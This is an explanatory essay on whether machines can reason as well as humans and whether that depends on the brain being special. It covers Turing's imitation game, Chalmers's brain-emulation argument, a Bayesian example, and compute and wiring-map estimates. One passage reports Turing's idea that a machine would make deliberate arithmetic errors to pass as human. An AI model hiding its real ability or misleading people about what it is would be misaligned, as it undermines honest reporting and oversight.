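# Whether machine reasoning can match human reasoning, and whether that depends on the human brain being special

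## What the two questions ask

Machine reasoning is what an artificial system does when it draws conclusions, solves new problems or makes plans. Since the 1940s, mathematicians, philosophers and neuroscientists have argued over whether it can ever be as good as human reasoning. This debate usually also raises the question of whether the human brain is special, which can mean at least five different things. The first question is about what machines can do and the second is about an organ, but people often answer one and assume they have answered both.

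Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, gave a clear example in a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025. He said that "the brain is a biological computer" and asked why a digital computer should not do the same things, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. He called this his one-sentence case that AI will match all human abilities, perhaps in three, five or ten years. But his premise about the brain is not enough to support his conclusion about machines. The brain could be a computer that nobody ever manages to copy, or that engineers copy only after several centuries.

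People make the same jump in the opposite direction. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a "heads in the sand" objection to thinking machines, that the consequences would be dreadful and so we should hope machines cannot think. He wrote that few people put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the matter, because we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected intellectual people to feel it most, since they value thinking most. He also discussed a theological version, that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given only to humans, so no machine or animal can think.

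*Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes a thought experiment that makes the two questions easier to separate. Visitors from another planet impress everyone with their mathematics and poetry, but they have no brains, only a mixture of gases inside them. Asking whether the visitors reason is different from asking what is remarkable about human brains.

### Computations, neural networks and language models

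A computation is a process that follows fixed rules step by step. Turing explained it using a human clerk who does sums. The clerk must follow a book of rules exactly and has as much paper as he needs. In a digital computer, a store replaces the paper and the rule book, an executive unit carries out the individual operations, and a control ensures that the machine follows its instructions in the right order. A typical instruction adds the number in one storage position to the number in another and puts the result back. Other instructions send the machine back to an earlier line until some condition holds, so a short list of rules can produce a very long process.

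Turing called a machine that jumps between definite states a discrete state machine. His smallest example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. A small table describes how the wheel moves. With the lever off, position 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1, and with the lever on, the wheel stays where it is. A digital computer that holds the table can work out what the wheel will do next, and so can imitate it. Given enough storage and speed, it can imitate any discrete state machine, which is why Turing called digital computers universal. He added that strictly speaking no discrete state machines exist, because everything really moves continuously. It is a separate question whether a brain is close enough to one for this result to apply.

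A neural network is a computation arranged as many simple units, a layout its inventors loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the total. A training program sets the weights automatically by feeding the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers therefore understand the training procedure much better than they understand the resulting network. Turing wanted his definition of a machine to allow for one that works even though its constructors cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods.

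For most of the last century, AI researchers preferred another approach. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the writer Yascha Mounk that most of them thought the ability to reason is what makes people special, and took logic as their model. Their view of what makes people special therefore shaped how they built machines.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They usually then train it further to answer questions and to reason. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, a system can learn a great deal just by predicting one step at a time. The essay's examples are language models and AlphaGo, a program that learned to predict future rewards in the board game Go and came to play long winning sequences. All these systems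 run on digital computers, so they are computations in Turing's sense.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion. He wrote that if its meaning lies in how people commonly use the words, then the way to answer it is an opinion poll. He considered this absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In the original version of Turing's game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight and has to say which is which. The answers are typed so that voices don't give anything away. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones that existed in 1950. He later described the version most people know, in which the two players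 are a machine and a man.

The typewriter separates intellectual capacities from physical ones. The machine's appearance doesn't count against it, and the interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. The imitation game therefore measures resemblance to people, and a machine can lose because it reasons better than they do.

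Turing acknowledged the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do, and he noted that a man who tried to pass as a machine would fail at once. He answered that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the imitation game well. A machine's success in the game is therefore much more informative than its failure.

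He also predicted that in about fifty years programmers would get computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He expected this to require a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, some six thousand times that of the Manchester computer of his day.

### What counts as human-level

Comparing machines with people requires a standard, and writers set very different ones. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set a higher standard, requiring systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

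Suppose there are ten kinds of mental task and the average adult scores 50 on each. A system scores 90 on seven of them, including arithmetic, vocabulary and chess, and 10 on the other three, which are reading a map, planning a week's work and learning a new card game by watching others play. If intelligence is the plain average of the ten scores, the system's is 66, which meets Chalmers's standard. The system doesn't meet Shulman and Bostrom's standard, because seven of the ten kinds of task are not virtually all of them.

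The example works only if a system's abilities can be averaged into a single score. Chalmers assumes such a measure for the sake of argument but grants that many researchers reject it, because there may be only many separate abilities, or because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Without such a measure, he would compare specific capacities, such as programming skill. Shulman and Bostrom's standard needs no overall score, but it does not specify which humans a system has to match. If it has to match specialists, a machine exactly as good as the average adult at everything would also fail, because the average adult cannot diagnose a rare disease or prove a theorem in topology.

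Shulman and Bostrom doubt that any machine will be uniformly at the human level, except perhaps one that closely simulates a human brain, because software is already far better than people in many fields. On their definition, a system that has just caught up with people in its weakest subjects will be well ahead of them in others. The term "human-level" is usable once the speaker has said which people and which tasks, and it then means that the system does those tasks at least as well as those people.

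### Possible, buildable, soon

"Machines will reason as well as people" can express three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim is that human-level machine reasoning is possible in principle, meaning that nothing in logic or the laws of nature rules it out. Rapaport defends part of this claim by arguing that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI will fail, though he says he is not arguing about physical limits. A stronger claim is that people can build such a machine, which also requires knowledge, money and materials. The strongest claim is that they will do so by some date. Anyone who accepts this third claim has to accept the other two, but a missed date refutes neither of them. For example, the statistician I. J. Good was wrong when he predicted in 1965 that a machine far beyond human intellect would exist by 2000, but such a machine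 may still be possible.

In *Will AI ever be as flexible as human intelligence?*, Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) asked 17 neuroscientists this question, and several of the answers make sense only if "possible" is kept separate from "buildable". André Fenton of New York University said that his intuition was "not for a very long time", but then asked why not in principle. Teresa Guillamón Vivancos of the Instituto de Neurociencias in Alicante said no, because people do not know how their own flexibility works and so can hardly build it outside themselves. Eleonora Russo of the University of Mainz said that either the mind is something beyond its physical elements, or there is no reason not to implement it in a machine once we understand how those elements work. But she also thinks that we will never understand the mind completely. A person who holds both of her views can believe that such a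 machine is possible even though people will never be able to build it.

Chalmers claims that there will be human-level AI "before long", by which he means within centuries, unless there are what he calls defeaters, such as disasters, a lack of interest, or a decision to prevent it. In 2010 he estimated a better than even chance of it before 2100, and said that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

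### Five senses of "special"

The claim of a *non-computable brain* is that human thought uses something no computer program can reproduce. Someone who says that no set of rules, however long, could get a computer to see the point of a joke is making this claim. It is about programs and need not apply to every possible machine. Chalmers reports that the physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but still considers the brain a mechanical system.

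*Unusual build* is the anatomical claim that the human brain has parts, wiring or an organisation that other brains lack. A dog owner makes this kind of claim when he says his dog can't do a crossword because its brain lacks the right parts. People often have in mind something like the neuroscientist Christof Koch's description of the brain as "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe", in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). In the same article, the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks. That is a different contrast, between biology and machines, which puts a mouse's nervous system on the same side as a person's.

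In the *lucky origin* sense, the human brain is special because evolution was extremely unlikely to produce human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this claim with a scenario called Hard Intelligence, in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces intelligence at the human level. A brain that is special in this sense may or may not be remarkable in any other way.

*Greater efficiency* means that the brain gets its results with less computing, data or energy than machines need. A small child, for example, can usually recognise a dog after meeting only a few. Two of the neuroscientists whom Cashin-Garbutt and Kim interviewed emphasised energy. Alison Barth of Carnegie Mellon University called it one of the major limits on AI and a problem that the brain has solved, and Julia Harris of the Francis Crick Institute pointed out that brains do very complex computations with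 much less energy.

*Inner understanding* is the claim that people understand what they think about and that a machine might not, even if it behaved the same way. A few follow-up questions usually expose a pupil who has memorized answers without understanding them, but they would not expose such a machine. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have defended versions of this claim. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, made a similar demand in 1949. He said that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it.

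### Judging by behaviour alone

Chalmers deals with this last demand by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He counts only a system's physical outputs as behaviour. The early AI researchers had done much the same in their 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, which Rapaport reprints in part. They described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

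Including dispositions in the measure rules out some tricks. Turing imagined a machine containing a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. Its output might be excellent, but it couldn't answer a question about why the poet chose a summer's day over a spring one. A measure that includes how a system would respond to other questions rightly gives the recording a low score.

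Chalmers's stipulation leaves out a system's internal properties, among which he lists consciousness, understanding and intentionality (the way a thought is about something). It also leaves out how the system reaches an answer, so one that finds a proof by a method no human would use gets the same credit as a mathematician. Chalmers's measure suits the researchers whom Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, calls technologists, who just want a system that solves a difficult problem. It misses the point for scientists, Stone's other group, who want an AI that could think like a human.

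He adopts this stipulation because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. He sets aside the inner aspects of mind without dismissing them, and argues separately that a system with the same internal computational structure as a person would have them too. But a reader can accept the stipulation, agree that some machine meets the human standard under it, and still think the machine understands nothing.

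## When the answer to one question settles the other

People who connect the two questions usually infer either that machines will match human reasoning because the brain is not special, or that machines will fall short because the brain is special. Both inferences need further premises, which people seldom state.

Neither answer settles the other, and people hold all four combinations of answers. Sutskever thinks that the brain is a biological computer and that machines will match it. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University disagrees on both points. The Genetic Literacy Project quotes him as saying, "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call themselves strict materialists but argue that machines with general human intelligence are impossible. Penrose thinks that no computer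 can have human understanding, but he told Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, that people could in principle build a genuinely intelligent device, perhaps not even a biological one.

### Ordinary things that nobody can build

*Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a careful version of the first inference. It argues that the brain produces intelligence, so intelligence is physically possible, so engineers can probably eventually invent a machine that produces it too. The site is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns about the dangers of superhuman AI.

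Anyone who thinks the brain works by physical processes alone can accept that a machine matching human reasoning is physically possible. Concluding that engineers will be able to build one requires another premise, that people will find some way to do what the brain does at a price they can afford. Many ordinary physical things are beyond what people can build or predict. Mount Everest is made of common rock, but nobody could afford to build a second one. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London a year from today, even though the air there follows well-known laws.

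MIRI's essay defends the step with examples from the history of science. The vitalists thought living things worked on different principles from dead matter, but in 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, by purely chemical means. Later in the century, the physicist Lord Kelvin still believed the influence of life on matter was infinitely beyond any science of his day. According to the essay, scientists and engineers have proved a long series of such guesses right, and the guess about intelligence is one more of the same kind.

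This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who declares intelligence a permanent mystery, but a weaker reason to expect success, because the essay lists only the guesses that came true. Estimating the probability of success would also require counting the natural things that engineers tried and failed to reproduce.

The amount of computing power required is a separate worry. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, Topper (2023) describes an argument he formed after reading Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI. A soap bubble takes the shape with the smallest possible surface without solving any equations, while a computer has to do a lot of arithmetic to find the same shape. Perhaps the brain produces intelligent behaviour the way the bubble produces its shape. A computer could still simulate the brain's physics, but if it had to track every atom, it would need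 far more computing power than anyone could realistically supply. A working brain would then be no evidence that a computer can do the same work with a realistic amount of computing power.

Topper later decided that this argument fails, because he had been confused about what computation is and whether bubbles get their shapes without computing. But even if the brain does compute, an engineer can't tell from that alone how much computing a machine would need.

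Landgrebe and Smith think the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, which faster computers would not fix. Simulating a brain from basic physics would require the right equation and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They do not claim that a computer with this information would fail. They also think the same difficulty affects complex systems in general, so on their view the brain could be quite ordinary and we would still be unable to simulate it. This argument applies only to machines that copy a brain. Their separate argument against machines that learn from data is that human behaviour keeps changing in ways that past data do not capture.

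The first inference is valid once its missing premise is added, but most of the disagreement is about that premise. Chalmers, who accepts the conclusion, conceded in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Pioneers of direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution had all made optimistic predictions that failed. He added that many of these predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time, and concluded that their failure should change our beliefs significantly.

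### What the second inference leaves out

Suppose a baker's bread rises because of a yeast that lives only in her kitchen. Her rivals might still sell bread that rises as high, by using baking soda or getting hold of the yeast. She keeps her advantage only if nothing else makes bread rise and nobody else can get the yeast.

The argument that machines will not match human reasoning because the brain is special needs two premises. The first is that no other method can lead to the same results, and the second is that nobody can put the special ingredient into a machine. If either is false, the argument fails.

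Nicolelis supplies the premise about the ingredient when he says that no engineering can reproduce the brain. The philosopher René Descartes gave an early defence of the premise about other methods. He argued that intelligence is a universal instrument that works in every situation, while machines "have need of some special adaptation for every particular action". He concluded that no machine could contain enough different adaptations to act in all the events of life as people do. *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI* (2018), from the Bradley Center, an institute that holds that humans will always remain exceptional compared with machines, quotes Descartes with approval.

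More recent writers often leave out the argument linking the two questions. In *The brain is not a computer*, the philosopher Dorothea Olkowski opposes the assumption that the brain is essentially a computer, which would make copying the mind in silicon only a matter of time. She objects that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow-acting and too entangled with the whole body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. If she is right, optimists about machine reasoning lose one of their reasons, but it takes a further argument to show that a machine without this chemistry would reason worse.

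### The same work done differently

MIRI's answer to the second inference is that the human brain is unlikely to be special, and that it wouldn't matter much if it were. The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and found winning moves very differently from how he did. MIRI argues that even if some part of biological reasoning were very hard to put into a machine, AI could likewise do the same kind of work in another way.

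Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion under standard tournament time controls, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. A member of the team told IEEE Spectrum, in *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*, that they had solved chess essentially by engineering, not by "digging into the essence of human intelligence." He said the machine relied mainly on brute force, though it also had many selective elements. Its designers did not need to identify any special gift for chess that Kasparov's brain might have had.

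The neuroscientist Romain Brette, whose work 王 (2026) reviews in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), had a similar exchange with researchers at the AI company DeepMind. Brette denies that the brain is a computer. He argues that engineers can set the weights in an artificial neural network to any values they like, but the connections in a brain change by themselves, with no user to adjust them. In 2019 he published a paper questioning whether "coding" is a good metaphor for what neurons do. The DeepMind researchers replied that AlphaGo's success had not depended on any view about how neurons code. So AlphaGo would play Go just as well even if Brette is entirely right about brains.

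But chess and Go are single games, and Deep Blue closely fits Descartes's description of a machine because it was specially adapted for chess and could do nothing else. Its victory shows that there is a second route to one human skill. Refuting the second inference completely would require other routes to everything people can do by reasoning, or at least to everything in the stated range of tasks. Large language models fit Descartes's description less closely, since the same network answers questions about law, cooking and algebra.

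### Building the special part

Chalmers points out that an AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. Even if Penrose is right about the brain's quantum processes, Chalmers sees no reason why people couldn't build an artificial system that uses them.

Chalmers answers Dreyfus in the same way. Dreyfus held that the brain does not follow rules for manipulating symbols, as most AI programs of his time did. Chalmers replies that the brain may still be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, for example a neural network, and that engineers could build one. Dreyfus may have been right about the programs he criticised, but events have favoured Chalmers's reply, because large language models are neural networks of this kind.

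Penrose's case is harder, because nobody knows how to build the device he has in mind. He told Patel that it would not work by computing and that it might belong to some future science. He thinks physicists first need a new theory for the boundary between quantum mechanics and the physics of everyday objects. Existing quantum computers would not be enough. Marks (2018), in *Human Consciousness May Not Be Computable*, explains that Penrose and his collaborator Stuart Hameroff do not propose that the brain works like a quantum computer, since Turing's universal machine could compute anything a quantum computer can, only far more slowly. If Penrose is right, an intelligent artefact is still possible, but building one may require a scientific revolution.

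Searle famously denied that running a program is enough for understanding, but he accepted that a man-made machine could think. *Searle's Chinese Room Argument* quotes him answering "obviously, yes" for a machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours. In an interview, *John Searle*, he said that nothing in principle prevents a machine with no biological parts from thinking.

Chalmers's reply is weakest against someone who thinks that part of the mind is non-physical and affects what the brain does. Chalmers grants that human-level AI might be impossible if engineers could neither imitate nor create that part. He sees little evidence for this view and thinks the evidence so far favours a mechanical brain, but he does not consider the question entirely settled.

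### What each sense of "special" would change

The table shows what would follow for human-level machine reasoning, judged by results, if the brain were special in each of the five senses.

| Sense | Effect on human-level machine reasoning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-computable brain | Rules it out for digital computers, but only if no program can get the same results another way. May delay it for other devices. | Engineers might build the special process into a machine that is not a computer, once they understand it. |
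| Unusual build | Delays it if machines need the same parts or wiring. Otherwise leaves it untouched. | People can study and copy an unusual structure, or do without it. |
| Lucky origin | Leaves the possibility untouched, but removes one reason to expect success soon. | Engineers do not have to wait for the accidents that evolution needed. |
| Greater efficiency | Delays it or makes it expensive. | A machine can use more computing, data or energy than a brain, as long as somebody can pay for it. |
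| Inner understanding | Leaves it untouched. | The claim allows that a machine without understanding could behave in exactly the same way. |

The brain's being special could rule out machines matching human reasoning only if the brain is non-computable and no other method could reason as well. An unusual physical structure might even help engineers build better AI. Quanta Magazine suggests they could learn from the brain's great variety of cells and its complex networks.

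A speaker at an event held by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines said he had been considering analog computation as a way to save energy, but then realised that digital systems might be better because people can make many copies of a model that behave identically. Machines that use a lot of energy could therefore outperform a brain that uses very little, if the machines can share what they learn. But if the difference in energy were large enough, no one could afford to run the machines, and the delay would in practice be permanent.

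The lucky-origin row is about what people can build, and the fact that intelligence evolved by luck would not make it harder to build. It would weaken one argument for optimism, which is that intelligence cannot be too difficult to produce because evolution produced it without foresight. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, observers would still find themselves on a planet where it did.

### An example with invented probabilities

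The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance that the brain is special is 0.2, and the chance that people will build human-level machines if it is not special is 0.95. The chance that they will build such machines if the brain is special depends on what "special" means.

Imagine 100 possible worlds, in 20 of which the brain is special. Of the 80 worlds with an ordinary brain, 76 get human-level machines. If specialness nearly rules machines out, with a chance of 0.05, only one of the 20 special worlds gets them. If it hardly matters, with a chance of 0.85, then 17 of the 20 do. The total chance of human-level machines is therefore:

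- Specialness nearly rules machines out: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.77
- Specialness hardly matters: 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.93

Suppose someone reads a book about the brain and raises her estimate that the brain is special from 0.2 to 0.8. If she thinks a special brain would nearly rule out machines matching human reasoning, her estimate that they will match it falls from 0.77 to 0.23. If she thinks it would hardly matter, her estimate falls only from 0.93 to 0.87.

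Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, runs the calculation backwards. Suppose human-level machines arrive. The chance that the brain is special is now the share of successful worlds in which it is special:

- Specialness nearly rules machines out: 0.01 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.01
- Specialness hardly matters: 0.17 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.18

In the first calculation, the arrival of machines that match human reasoning lowers the probability that the brain is special almost to zero. In the second, it barely changes that probability, because such machines would probably arrive even if the brain were special. If the chance of their arriving were 0.95 whether or not the brain was special, the probability that it is special would stay at exactly 0.2.

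### Which claims a machine's success can refute

If a machine reasons as well as humans do, its success is evidence against a claim that the brain is special only to the extent that the claim made such success unlikely. For example, when Wöhler made urea in the laboratory, he refuted the claim that only living bodies can make it, but he did not show how the body makes it.

A machine that matched human reasoning would not change the estimate for inner understanding, because that claim already allows for a machine that behaves exactly as people do. It would barely change the estimates for an unusual build or a lucky origin. If a computer proved theorems as well as the best mathematicians, the human brain would still have the same wiring and evolutionary history. To test these two claims, researchers need to compare brains or study how intelligence evolved. A machine that filled a warehouse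 and used as much electricity as a town would not refute the claim that the brain is more efficient, but one that did the same work with less energy than a brain would.

The claim that the brain is non-computable is the most exposed to evidence from machines, because many of its defenders say that no program will reason as well as people. If a digital computer did so over the full range of tasks, they would have to give up that prediction, but they could keep the claim about the brain by saying that the computer used a different method. Deep Blue's victory did not show that Kasparov chose his moves the way the machine did. So anyone who uses Deep Blue to argue that specialness is no obstacle to machines must also accept that the success of machines is weaker evidence against specialness. In the numerical example, this person should not use 0.05 as the chance of success with a special brain,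 because that figure is reasonable only if other methods hardly ever work.

The kind of machine that succeeds also matters. If engineers built a device that used Penrose's quantum process, and it reasoned as well as people while every ordinary computer failed, his claim about the brain would become more believable.

If people never build human-level machines, the probability that the brain is special rises from 0.2 to about 0.83 if a special brain would make such machines nearly impossible, and to about 0.43 if it would make little difference. Topper admits that he had never treated the failures of early AI as evidence that AI was impossible, only as a sign that researchers needed different methods. Dreyfus complained that AI researchers reasoned this way whatever happened. He was right that repeated failures should count as some evidence against AI, but they are much weaker evidence than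 never succeeding would be, since a project may fail only because its designers chose a bad method or ran out of money.

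## The argument from simulating a human brain

Engineers who copied a human brain in enough detail would not have to know what, if anything, makes it special. If its wiring is unusual, the copy would have the same unusual wiring, and it would not matter how unlikely the brain's evolution had been. Chalmers bases an argument for human-level AI on this kind of copy. He calls it an emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. The argument has three premises:

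1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be human-level AI within centuries, unless a disaster or something similar prevents it. In his reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he relied mainly on this argument and gave his other argument, from evolution, a secondary role.

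*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to explain how an emulation differs from an imitation. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one.

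### Whether the brain is a machine

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system in which laws govern the parts and how they interact. The heart is a machine in this sense, and every other organ appears to be one too. He sees no reason in biology or physics to make an exception for the brain.

Some critics think the brain does something that no computer can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argues this from a theorem in mathematical logic, and Penrose holds a similar view. Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the commentaries reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield also considers the brain non-computational. Chalmers replies that engineers could build the special process into a machine. That would save his conclusion but change the simulation argument, because engineers would need a new kind of device and could no longer just run a program.

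Dualists hold that some aspects of the mind, such as consciousness, are not physical. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, and not all forms threaten his argument. Suppose a woman touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away. One dualist might say that her nerves and muscles explain the whole movement and the feeling of pain is a non-physical extra. An emulation of her brain would then still pull the hand away. Another might say that the non-physical pain changed what her neurons did. If so, a simulation of her physical brain would leave out one of the causes of her behaviour.

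Chalmers doubts that non-physical causes of this kind exist but leaves the question open. He adds that even if consciousness affects behaviour, there is little reason to believe engineers couldn't emulate its effects.

### Whether people will be able to emulate it

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect that scientists will be able to emulate the human brain. Scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no limit to this progress. He also claims that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of these processes would emulate any machine.

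According to Awret, the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. If he is right, Chalmers loses one of his reasons for the premise, but the premise could still be true, because an emulation only has to reproduce approximate behaviour. A plumber can work out how long a bath takes to fill without following a single water molecule, and the brain may allow similar shortcuts. If tiny errors made the emulation choose tea when the original person would have chosen coffee, it could still reason just as well. To defeat the premise, Plotnitsky would have to show that the details a computer misses affect how well people think. Landgrebe and Smith, who object that nobody can measure the starting state of every particle in a brain, would have to show the same thing.

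Chalmers's reply to Plotnitsky is mostly about how long it would take to simulate a brain. Chalmers thinks it more than likely that by the end of this century people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity (the way they change with experience) very well. He allows another century for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

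Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, objects that a brain is inseparable from its environment. Chalmers answers that engineers could give the emulation a robot body, or simulate the person's physical and cultural surroundings as well, although this would take more computing. How much more depends on how realistic the surroundings have to be. For example, an emulated accountant would need colleagues to talk to, but probably not realistic weather.

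The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argues that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design a machine that surpasses them. Chalmers replies that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theory, which researchers could develop later by experimenting on the emulation. Similarly, a person can photocopy a page in a language she cannot read. But photocopiers work because their designers knew that only the pattern of ink matters, and nobody yet knows what the equivalent is in a brain. An essay in The New Atlantis similarly argues that researchers will be able to emulate a brain only when they know which of its physical properties they can leave out.

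### Whether an emulation would be human-level AI

Searle and Block argue that even a successful emulation of a brain might have no mind, but Chalmers judges an emulation only by its behaviour. By that standard, the third premise is close to true by definition, since a person's behaviour includes her answers to questions and her solutions to problems. The premise does depend on whose brain engineers copy, because an emulated newborn would need years of upbringing before it could reason as well as an average adult.

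Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as separate. An emulation that ran 1,000 times slower than a brain would still count as human-level, even though it would take almost 17 hours to do one minute's thinking. It would prove that a machine can reason as well as a person, but it would be too slow for most practical work.

Emulating a human brain also wouldn't directly produce a machine that reasons better than people, because making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it smarter than the original. Chalmers thinks that to build such a machine, engineers would have to modify the emulation, run it on faster hardware, or use what they learned from it to develop another method.

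### How much detail is enough

A typical neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses. When these signals raise its voltage far enough, it fires, sending a short electrical pulse to other neurons. Modellers can represent this process at several levels of detail.

A very simple model of a neuron tracks a single voltage. Incoming signals raise the voltage, which gradually leaks away, and when it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and the voltage resets. A Hodgkin-Huxley model also calculates how channels in the cell's membrane open and close to produce the pulse. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron and its branches into many short sections, each with its own voltage. Modellers can add more detail by simulating individual molecules, or use less by treating a whole population of similar neurons as one unit with an average firing rate.

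Anyone emulating a brain also has to decide what to include besides neurons and synapses. The emulation may need glia (the brain's other main type of cell), gap junctions (direct electrical connections between neurons), and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave). Zanichelli and colleagues write that experts disagree about which of these details are necessary, and that only experiments can settle the question.

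The obvious experiment is to emulate one animal at several levels of detail and find the coarsest version that still behaves like it. Nobody has managed this, even for a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues think the roundworm *C. elegans* is probably the only common laboratory animal simple enough to model at very high resolution. But results from this worm might not apply to people, because most of its neurons probably use gradually varying signals instead of firing pulses.

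### What the computing would cost

Shulman and Bostrom list how much computing it takes to simulate one neuron in real time, using figures from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. They measure this in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does each second. Multiplying by the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives the totals in the last column.

| Model | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for a human brain |
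|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 | about 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | about 10¹⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Multi-compartment neurons | 1.2 billion to 12 billion | about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012, the most powerful supercomputer in the world did about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That was 100 times what the very simple model needs, a tenth of what the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs, and at most a ten-thousandth of what the multi-compartment model needs. They also noted that ordinary computers had recently become ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would take 40 to 47 years to go from being fast enough for the very simple model to being fast enough for the multi-compartment one. A forecast of when computers will be fast enough for emulation therefore depends mostly on a guess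 about how much detail emulation needs.

More recent estimates have not removed this uncertainty. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), puts a human-scale simulation at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, between the last two rows of the table. For a mouse brain, the summary gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the full report gives about 10¹⁴, 50 to 100 times less.

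Memory and the connections between chips may be greater obstacles than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues consider them the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. They estimate that a human-scale simulation needs one to three million gigabytes of memory. The AI chips with the most memory that they considered in 2025 held 288 gigabytes each, so the simulation would need roughly 3,500 to 10,000 of them just to store its data, and these chips would constantly have to exchange signals.

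All these figures are for copying the brain's activity. A machine that matched the brain's performance in some other way might need much less computing.

### The wiring maps so far

Even with a computer that could run 86 billion model neurons, researchers would still need to know how to connect them. To make a wiring map, or connectome, researchers usually cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far this work had progressed by late 2025.

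| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | About ten maps from different individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, but an unfinished map |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain, mostly unchecked |

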